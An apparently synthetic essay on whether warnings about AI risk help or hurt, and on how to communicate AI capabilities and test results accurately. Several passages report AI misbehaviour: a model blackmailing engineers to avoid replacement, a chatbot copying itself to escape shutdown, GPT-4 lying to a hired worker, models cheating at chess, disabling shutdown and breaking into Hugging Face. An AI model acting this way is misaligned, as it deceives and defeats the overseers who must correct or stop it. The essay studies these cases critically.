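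A risk warning may still persuade politicians that the subject is urgent. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg found no reaction to earlier resignations that was as quick or as evenly spread between parties. However, some of the activity was already under way, and a speech commits a politician to little.

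The public is alarmed, but it is less clear what it wants politicians to do. When the Politico poll offered a choice between pausing development and continuing it for the sake of the benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. A senator who cites the 48% as support for a ban is therefore probably counting many people who would accept a weaker measure.

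## Do warnings about AI do more harm than good?

A warning about AI can win support for safety rules and still do harm in other ways. Critics make four main complaints: that warnings advertise AI, that failed warnings lead people to ignore later ones, that warnings attracted some of the people who now build AI, and that AI models trained on them behave worse.

### Warnings as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The critic accepts a company's boasts about its technology and objects only to the consequences. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, which Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". Someone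 who warns that Meta controls people's minds is repeating what Meta tells investors.

Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he later complained that scholars who denounce technology's harms often study whatever is new and hyped instead of what already hurts people. Vice applied Vinsel's idea to claims that AI will kill everyone.

One argument is that when an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, the warning makes the company more valuable, whatever else it does. It implies that AI is immensely powerful, and investors and customers pay more for a product they think is powerful. Serazio (2026) writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations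 of around a trillion dollars.

The argument leaves out what a warning costs the company. Suppose investors think a company will be worth $2 trillion if AI transforms the economy and $200 billion if it doesn't. Before accounting for regulation, a warning that raises their estimate of the chance of transformation from 20% to 25% raises the company's value from $560 billion to $650 billion. But the warning may also make strict regulation more likely. Suppose regulation would halve the company's value, and investors thought it had a 10% chance of happening before the warning. If the warning raises that chance above about 36%, the company ends up worth less than before.

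Regulation doesn't always hurt AI companies, however. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) argues that the immediate danger is that the people building AI will decide how governments regulate it. A large company could gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Nobody has measured whether warnings have raised or lowered the companies' value overall.

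Warnings about AI have caused some legal trouble for AI companies. Claims Journal reported that in November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, citing the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* also uses the warnings to argue against the companies. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI are weaker evidence that warnings cause legal trouble, because the agency reportedly asked about safety incidents, which could have prompted the investigation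 without any warnings.

It is also hard to explain warnings as advertising when they come from people who had little to sell. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning when he did. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) appeared in The Nation, a left-wing magazine that sells no AI and wants aggressive regulation.

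Ball argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. That would explain sincere warnings, but it contradicts the idea that the warnings are a trick. The more interesting complaint still applies, which is that journalists treat people who build AI as experts on what it will do to the world.

Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", but accepts that the risks may be real. Messer (2026) is less careful in *The death of humanity*, claiming that everyone who tells the story of humanity's end is selling something and that the story is false. Messer instead expects "the most magical age in human history", a prediction that would help sell AI at least as well as the warnings do.

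A warning can be true even if the person giving it has something to gain. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. If an AI company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning isn't evidence of the danger. Listeners then need other evidence, but the company's motive gives them no reason to conclude that AI is safe. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suggest that executives may support a slowdown for selfish reasons but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

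If warnings do work as advertising, the harm could go beyond share prices. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) blames exaggerated accounts of AI's abilities for its use in war and health care before it was ready. This is plausible because people readily follow systems they trust, but a hospital manager is more likely to have bought software because of an ordinary sales pitch than because of warnings that AI might end the world.

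### GPT-2 and the boy who cried wolf

The *false-alarm effect* is the tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved wrong. It counts against warnings about AI only if earlier warnings were wrong, people noticed, and they are less likely to act on a correct warning as a result. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) offers examples of mistaken warnings, complaining of nearly a decade of "dramatic hand-wringing over relatively innocuous technology", beginning with GPT-2.

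In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It published a small version but held back the full one because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI's announcement was more tentative, calling the decision an experiment and saying the company was not sure it was right. In August two computer science graduates from Brown University published a copy they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

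The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, but withholding the model was probably not an overreaction. The main harm was that other researchers waited nine months for it. Weighed against the loss the delay might have prevented, even a small chance of serious misuse would have justified it. OpenAI was also right about the kind of misuse to expect, since people now use much better models to write spam and fake news. The headline hurt OpenAI's credibility, and Sharp repeats it seven years later.

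Sharp's other examples are warnings that have not yet been proved wrong. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030. In September 2026 he worried that a swarm of AI agents could become capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months, so people can start judging that warning in 2027. His estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe for civilisation is harder to check, because civilisation could avoid catastrophe even if the estimate were right.

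### What weather warnings show

Weather services issue enough warnings for researchers to measure the false-alarm effect. In 2008, three quarters of American tornado warnings were false alarms. Between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms, after researchers adjusted for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is a large effect, although areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the adjustment missed.

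*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) avoids that problem by using an experiment. Its 354 participants used a temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. Some groups got more false alarms than others. False alarms had a significant but moderate effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. People followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, but slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference.

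The wording of a warning also matters. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found that flat recommendations to act were more vulnerable to the false-alarm effect than forecasts with probabilities, because they sounded more certain than they were. By the same reasoning, a warning of "a 10% chance within a decade" should lose less credibility than "AI will kill us all" if the decade passes safely.

People's responses to weather warnings are only a rough guide to how they respond to warnings about AI. A town warned of icy roads learns by morning whether they froze, and it can check the forecaster's later warnings too. An AI warning may concern something that happens once or never, and people may remember a few famous statements rather than how often such warnings were right.

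Even a strong false-alarm effect wouldn't make silence the best policy. Suppose a disaster would kill 100 people and a warning would save 60 of them, because 60% of people respond. If the warning is a false alarm, the response to the next one falls to 54%. There is a 30% chance that a similar disaster comes later, so the false alarm costs 1.8 lives on average. Let *p* be the chance that the present danger is real. Leaving aside the cost of the precaution itself, the warning saves more lives than it costs when

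60*p* > 1.8(1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above about 3%. Warning people about every danger with a 1% chance would do harm here, but warning them about one with a 10% chance would not.

Nobody would be left to read about an extinction warning that came true, so people who look back at past warnings will find only ones that didn't, however well founded they were. It is fairer to judge the people who give these warnings by how their smaller predictions turn out.

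### Forecasts that were too low

Benjamin Todd, who writes about advanced AI, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI's abilities, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters (the people with the best record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months usually took between six and 18.

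| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

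The least accurate forecast was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated in a survey when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, a problem about the equations for fluid flow.

This is a good reply to anyone who learned from GPT-2 to discount claims about what AI will soon be able to do. Over those 18 months, assuming that the companies were exaggerating would have been less accurate than believing them. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but the survey and the superforecasters' answers don't depend on his opinions.

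The record is a much weaker reply to Sharp, whose main complaint is about predictions of harm. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. Sharp could accept every figure in the table and still argue that people will keep control. He notes, for example, that launching a nuclear missile takes several people and that large banks keep backups disconnected from any network. The record is a reason to believe warnings about how capable AI will be, but it provides little evidence about whether capable AI will be hard to control.

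### Did warnings attract the people who built AI?

A warning that AI could give its owner enormous power may make some listeners want to own it, or to stop somebody worse from owning it. If they start companies, AI advances faster and more competitors have reason to skimp on safety. Marcus (2026) claims in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that whenever people scream that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". A post published by 4S, a society of scholars who study science and technology, describes more generally how excitement about an innovation brings in resources and new people.

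Marcus offers no testimony from an investor. AI models also improved and sold better during the same years, which would have attracted the money even without the warnings.

The evidence about founders is better. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others in December. The email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is strong evidence because Altman wrote it privately at the time. But it shows distrust of Google as well as fear of AI, and a founder can have ambitions he doesn't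 mention.

Altman also wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence (AGI), helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is direct testimony but less reliable, because Altman was recalling events from years earlier and seems to have been teasing a critic. The claim about DeepMind's funding has independent support, because its founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

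Anthropic is another example. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and their company is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

These cases show that warnings influenced who built AI, but not that AI would have arrived much later without them. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were soon bidding for their tiny firm. Those companies could see that better image recognition was valuable without a warning about extinction. Warnings also drew people into AI safety research, and any count of the extra competitors should include these extra researchers as well.

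The argument is also weaker today than it was in 2015, when few investors took human-level AI seriously. Investors can now see the opportunity from companies that take in $100 billion a year. Hardly any founder or investor has yet to hear that AI could be powerful, but a new warning might still influence a government that has not yet decided whether to race.

### Warnings as training data

Warnings might also change the AI itself. A language model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. If that text usually portrays AI as treacherous, a model later given the role of an AI assistant may predict treacherous behaviour and act that way. In 2025 the researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where *misalignment* means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. Such harm would fall outside the definition of belief-driven harm, which holds the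 AI constant.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a small model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents given to one version and well in those given to the other.

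The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in scenarios drawn from articles and podcasts, but not in those drawn from textbooks.

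| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour had a far greater effect than documents about bad behaviour. Adding the latter raised misaligned choices by six points on questions that matched the documents and not at all on other questions. Those documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly four million posts of 1,000 words, so one more essay about dangerous AI would make no measurable difference.

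Removing discussion of AI had a clearer effect, but the filter took out general discussion of AI and science fiction about evil machines as well as warnings, so the result can't show how much safety researchers' writing contributed. Choosing at random would also give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text did only slightly better than chance and may have barely understood the questions.

Companies train models further before release to make them behave as assistants. When Tice and colleagues did this and instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because it had learned to recognise bad behaviour and so could more easily learn to avoid it. This is evidence against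 a simple rule that frightening text makes models worse. However, Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, their models were far weaker than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

Anthropic has evidence from a larger model. In tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers to avoid being replaced, and the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind this explanation. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests it fell back on what it had learned about AI in general. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AI cut the rate of blackmail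 from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues found that adding good stories helped, but this does not show that bad stories caused the problem. They did not remove the bad stories, and they mainly attribute the problem to a gap in Anthropic's own safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and did not prepare the model to act through software tools. Blaming the internet is also convenient for Anthropic, because the company chose the training text.

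Developers can fix the problem without asking people to stop writing warnings about AI. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples in the last tenth of training, and the further-trained models scored only two to four percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability. The case for leaving text out of the training data is stronger for technical details, such as how researchers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when it isn't being monitored.

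### The case for speaking plainly

People who warn about extinction argue that the public should hear what they tell each other. Coxon wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If that is true, the public and regulators who rely on official statements will underestimate how worried the people building AI are. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with the post, which supports Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe.

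In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher gives another reason not to wait for proof before warning people about AI. Models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so future tests will reveal less about how they would behave if nobody could control them. The researcher predicts, "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." If the researcher is right, later evidence will be more reassuring but no more reliable, and people who wait for proof before giving a warning may never get it.

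Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepts much of this. He thinks AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and he defended Coxon against personal attacks. He also values Coxon's account of what people at the companies think. But he doesn't think working on AI makes someone an expert on war or on how societies survive disasters. He has never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligent machine, even one that wanted to take over, would kill every human. He also thinks a decade of such talk has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful.

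Other critics accept some claims about AI and reject others. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separates AI safety from AI doom. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet but object to treating it as a separate, superintelligent species. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worries that people who blindly believe in extinction will miss economic and social upheaval. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that such warnings draw attention away from data centres and weapons, although Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such distraction among individual readers.

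For many decisions it doesn't matter whether Marcus or Hubinger is right about extinction. Suppose AI had no chance of killing everyone but a 10% chance of killing one person in a hundred. That would still mean about eight million deaths on average, easily enough to justify outside testing and mandatory accident reports. The disagreement matters more for proposals to stop development altogether. Survivors of a disaster can learn from it, so someone who rules out extinction can accept more risk in exchange for AI's benefits than someone who doesn't.

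## Responsible communication about AI capabilities and risks

People who speak publicly about AI should want their listeners to believe what the evidence supports and to respond in proportion. Neither reassurance nor alarm reliably achieves this. Suppose a danger has a 15% chance of happening, a cheap precaution is worth taking if the chance is above 10%, and an expensive one only if it is above 50%. People will skip the cheap precaution if a soothing message leaves them thinking the chance is 5%, and they will take both if a frightening one leaves them thinking it is 60%. They will correctly take only the cheap precaution if their estimate is between 10% and 50%.

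### Informing or persuading

In 2020 the journalist Michael Blastland and four colleagues published five rules for communicating evidence. Communicators should inform people rather than persuade them, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance. False balance means giving a weak case as much room as a strong one. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, a research group in Cambridge, describes the aim as letting people make up their own minds, "informed by the evidence, not persuaded by the communicator".

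Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested the rules together. In April 2021, nearly 2,000 British adults who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine read one of two texts. The first, adapted from the National Health Service's website, described the vaccines only as safe and effective. The second also covered how well they worked, how often they caused side effects and what was still unknown. Overall, readers trusted the two texts about equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, but people who doubted the vaccines trusted the second text more.

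In the second experiment, on a new nuclear power plant, readers trusted the balanced text more, but the persuasive text left them more supportive of nuclear power. A scientist who will have to warn the same people again in five years has more reason to protect their trust than a campaigner who needs votes this month. The experiments measured reactions to a single text, so they can't show how years of persuasion affect trust. Three of the people who wrote the rules also helped to test them, though the team had registered its main measures in advance.

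Campaigners are entitled to persuade, and audiences expect them to, but researchers and companies cause problems when they present a campaign as a summary of the evidence. In the research magazine Horizons, the epidemiologist Matthias Egger warns that scientists quickly lose trust when they seem to be on a mission of their own. He also regrets that he and many others underestimated the coronavirus and did not do more to highlight uncertainties, such as whether new variants would emerge. Being open about uncertainty can therefore make a message either more or less worrying.

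### The chatbot that copied itself

The most basic rule is to say what somebody observed and under what conditions. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot whose developers planned to replace it with a different version on another server. He said the researchers then discovered that it had copied itself onto that server, and he concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down".

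Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, from April 2026, compares the story with transcripts from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Hinton's version had lost several conditions:

| Condition of the test | What listeners would assume without it |
|---|---|
| Researchers gave the chatbot a goal and told it that nothing else mattered | The chatbot had its own reasons to resist |
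| They planted a message saying that the company was replacing it because of that goal | The conflict arose by itself |
| The message also pointed out a way to avoid replacement | The chatbot thought of the plan unaided |
| Models behaved like this only some of the time | Any chatbot would do it |

With the test conditions included, the story is that a chatbot sometimes copied itself when researchers told it to pursue a goal at any cost and showed it that its replacement would end that pursuit. This is less frightening but not entirely reassuring, because companies also give AI agents goals and let them read email.

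Hinton told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent system will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. The test fits this theory, and the missing conditions don't refute it. But the test doesn't support another remark of his, "They want to survive like we do", because the researchers had supplied the goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts the theory itself. She points out that someone who agrees to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start by gathering resources and making sure nobody can stop them.

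Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a report on how the company tested the model. Apollo's best-known paper on such tests covered older models, so he may have had a different test in mind. His audience had no way to find out, which is a good reason to name the test when telling such a story.

A famous person may also repeat an account of an AI test that already left out the test's conditions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often described how GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, hired a human to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots and lied that it had a vision impairment. The model did make up the lie, but researchers had told it to hire somebody, given it an account and a false name, and operated the website on its behalf. OpenAI's system card omitted the instructions, and Harari's version closely follows the card.

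The essay in Quanta Magazine goes too far in the other direction when it concludes that there is no reason to fear an AI with a will to live unless people tell it to have one. A test in which researchers supplied the goal can't show what a model would do without one. The essay also came out before OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so it could not account for that incident.

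### How researchers describe their experiments

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, traces part of the problem to the research papers. It compares research on AI *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers wrote down such moments without working out how often random signing would produce one. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

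Summerfield and colleagues think many studies of AI scheming rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, don't define what would count as scheming, and use words like "pretending" without enough evidence. They also suspect a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and also told it that another was better, it might waver between the two, and nobody would be alarmed. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing much the same thing.

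In another example, researchers reported that models hacked a chess program to avoid losing. One model tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the researchers' definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that how much evidence a claim needs depends on what it asserts. A session log is enough to establish that a model disabled a shutdown command, but claiming that it did so to preserve itself requires experiments that rule out other explanations. In one well-known case of apparent resistance to shutdown, researchers later traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

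Researchers in the field accept some of this criticism. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) concedes that the experiments are unrealistic and often lack hypotheses, but argues that they still point to worrying behaviour that could become catastrophic as companies deploy more capable models. Some people who run such tests add that a single failure disproves the claim that a model always follows its rules, even if it doesn't show how often the model breaks them. They also defend words like "deceive", arguing that nobody can define deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes. The choice of words may matter less than leaving out the test conditions, since Hou and colleagues found that human-sounding language by itself hardly changed readers' views of AI.

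A harder objection is that scheming could be so disastrous that researchers should accept weak evidence of it. Summerfield and colleagues reply that importance should not affect how people assess evidence. The logic of precautions supports them, because a larger possible loss lowers the probability at which a precaution is worth taking but doesn't make the danger more probable. A researcher can put the chance of scheming at 5% and still argue that this is enough to act on.

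### Compared with what, and out of how many

A true figure can do harm when people don't know what to compare it with. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues described an example in 2007. In 1995, British officials warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. The studies behind the warning had found clots in about two of every 7,000 women on the newer pills, compared with one in 7,000 on the older ones. Officials could have accurately described the increase as one extra case in 7,000, which would have been far less frightening.

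Reassuring figures need the same treatment. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* lists "90% effectiveness of the vaccine" among official statements that left out essential information. Suppose 100 of 10,000 unvaccinated people fall ill, and 10 of 10,000 vaccinated people do. The vaccine is then 90% effective, but someone could easily think that 10% of vaccinated people will fall ill, when the true figure is 0.1%.

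In AI safety tests, the right baseline is often above zero. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Gupta and colleagues trained a small model on harmless but unpopular tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. If the same model gave 8% misaligned answers after training on insecure code, the insecurity of the code might explain only about two of those eight percentage points.

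Measured rates of misbehaviour also depend on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored existing answers, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI model did the grading and what threshold they used. A careless writer could report that misbehaviour had more than tripled when the answers had not changed. For misuse by people, estimates of marginal risk already include a baseline.

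### Putting numbers on uncertainty

Words such as "could" and "serious risk" mean very different things to different people. In 1951 a group of American intelligence analysts all agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, later asked them what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) gave people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some readers saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be higher or lower. Combining four experiments gave these changes in trust, in standard deviations:

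| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | down 0.15 | down 0.03, too little to distinguish from no change |
| Words alone | down 0.55 | down 0.21 |

Readers can reasonably trust the figure slightly less after learning that it is less exact than it looked. The researchers then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where about 1,500 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the official 3.9% noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Adding only the word "estimated" did not clearly change how uncertain the figure seemed.

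*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures among 10,519 people in 12 countries. A further experiment in Britain extended the result to projections of future deaths. This is encouraging for AI forecasts, but statisticians calculate ranges like these from data, while Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. A range can make such a judgement look like a measurement, so the speaker should also explain the basis for the estimate and what would change it.

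Speakers should keep findings and forecasts in separate sentences. "The model cheated in 12 of 100 runs" is a finding that other researchers can check by repeating the test. "Models like this will cheat their users within two years" is a forecast, which may be wrong even if the test was perfect. The argument for this rule is mainly logical, but Hinton's advice about radiologists shows what can happen without it. He was right that AI would get much better at reading scans, but students heard that the profession was ending.

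### Checking and correcting

Listeners also need to know who has checked a claim and what they checked. In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues could find no formal peer review of any of the main studies of AI scheming that they had cited as evidence. Even a check with good results can miss an important fault. The makers of one test of AI deception reported that its automatic grading agreed with humans 97.1% of the time, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of the test's scenarios lacked the facts a grader would need to recognise a false answer.

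When a claim turns out to be wrong, whoever made it should quickly correct it for the same audience. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of corrections and found that, on average, a correction did not completely remove the effect of the false claim. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error. They worked less well if they were delayed, if people had heard the claim several times, or if its source seemed credible. These findings suggest that a famous scientist's mistake in a popular lecture is especially hard to undo, and that a note on a website would not be enough.

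Quanta Magazine corrected an essay that had mischaracterised how humans guided GPT-4, and added a dated note at the end. The correction helps new readers, but people who read the first version will probably never see it.

### Rewriting an alarming sentence

The results about lattices that Anthropic published on November 30, 2026, show how the rules work together. Suppose a journalist has written, "AI has cracked the encryption meant to protect us from quantum computers." The word "cracked" is false, and the rest gives readers no way to judge the danger. Each rule replaces or adds a sentence:

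| Rule | New sentence |
|---|---|
| Say what somebody observed | Anthropic's AI has found a new way to attack a type of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. |
| Give the conditions | The attack needs a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. |
| Give the baseline | Against the current US standards, it would take vastly more computing than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. |
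| Separate the forecast | Cryptographers expect somebody to improve the attack soon. |
| State the uncertainty | They don't know whether it will ever threaten the standards, and have not put a probability on it. |
| Say who has checked | This is the assessment of a panel of outside cryptographers, several of whom had the results for two weeks before publication. |
| Say what people can do | Organisations should continue moving to the new encryption, because a quantum computer could break the old kind much more easily. |

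The new version is about ten times as long, so the headline still has to be short. "AI finds new attack on quantum-proof encryption, but older attacks are faster" would be accurate. The fifth row has no number because the panel gave none, and a journalist would mislead readers more by making up a number than by admitting that it was missing.

Specialists need more detail. The CIRG panel advises them to choose the highest security level their application can support, combine methods that rely on different mathematics, and build systems that let them quickly replace any one method. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) uses a question-and-answer format that separates people who already use the standards from those who are planning to, so readers can find the relevant advice without understanding lattices.

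Reassuring versions can also break the rules. The headline of *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) continues "not a reason to worry". That was sensible advice for most people on the day, but it tells readers how to feel without giving the comparison that would justify it. Reuters, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), reported that the result had lowered Anthropic's own "long-term confidence" in two standards. An engineer designing a system to last thirty years should know that. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) says both that there is no immediate threat and that nobody should dismiss the result.

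The rewritten paragraph also needs a date. Two days after Anthropic's papers came out, the NSA warned about separate weaknesses in older encryption. A reader who had seen only the lattice story could have wrongly concluded that the panel had already dealt with those weaknesses.

### Blunt or moderate

Jacob Coxon complained that AI researchers are blunter in private than in public. People who prefer moderation worry that blunt warnings frighten the public and discredit the field if nothing happens. Stating a probability settles part of this dispute. A researcher who says "I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and this is my judgement rather than a measurement" is being blunt about the danger and moderate about the evidence. A researcher who believes this misleads people by publicly mentioning only "challenges" or by saying that AI will kill everyone.

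They would still disagree about emphasis. Starting with the 10% will get more attention than starting with the 90%. Experiments on climate messages suggest that gloomy facts lead people to share more but not to put in more effort. After a false alarm, people who use weather forecasts lose less confidence in probabilities than in flat instructions. This evidence favours plain numbers over dramatic language, although none of it comes from warnings about AI.

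### When to disclose

Waiting for outside experts gives rumours time to spread, as it did with the lattice papers, and secrets are hard to keep. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the main paper's title, a short code computed from the text, to prove that he knew it. It is impractical to work out a text from a good hash, but anyone can check whether a guess produces the same code. Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models try plausible ones.

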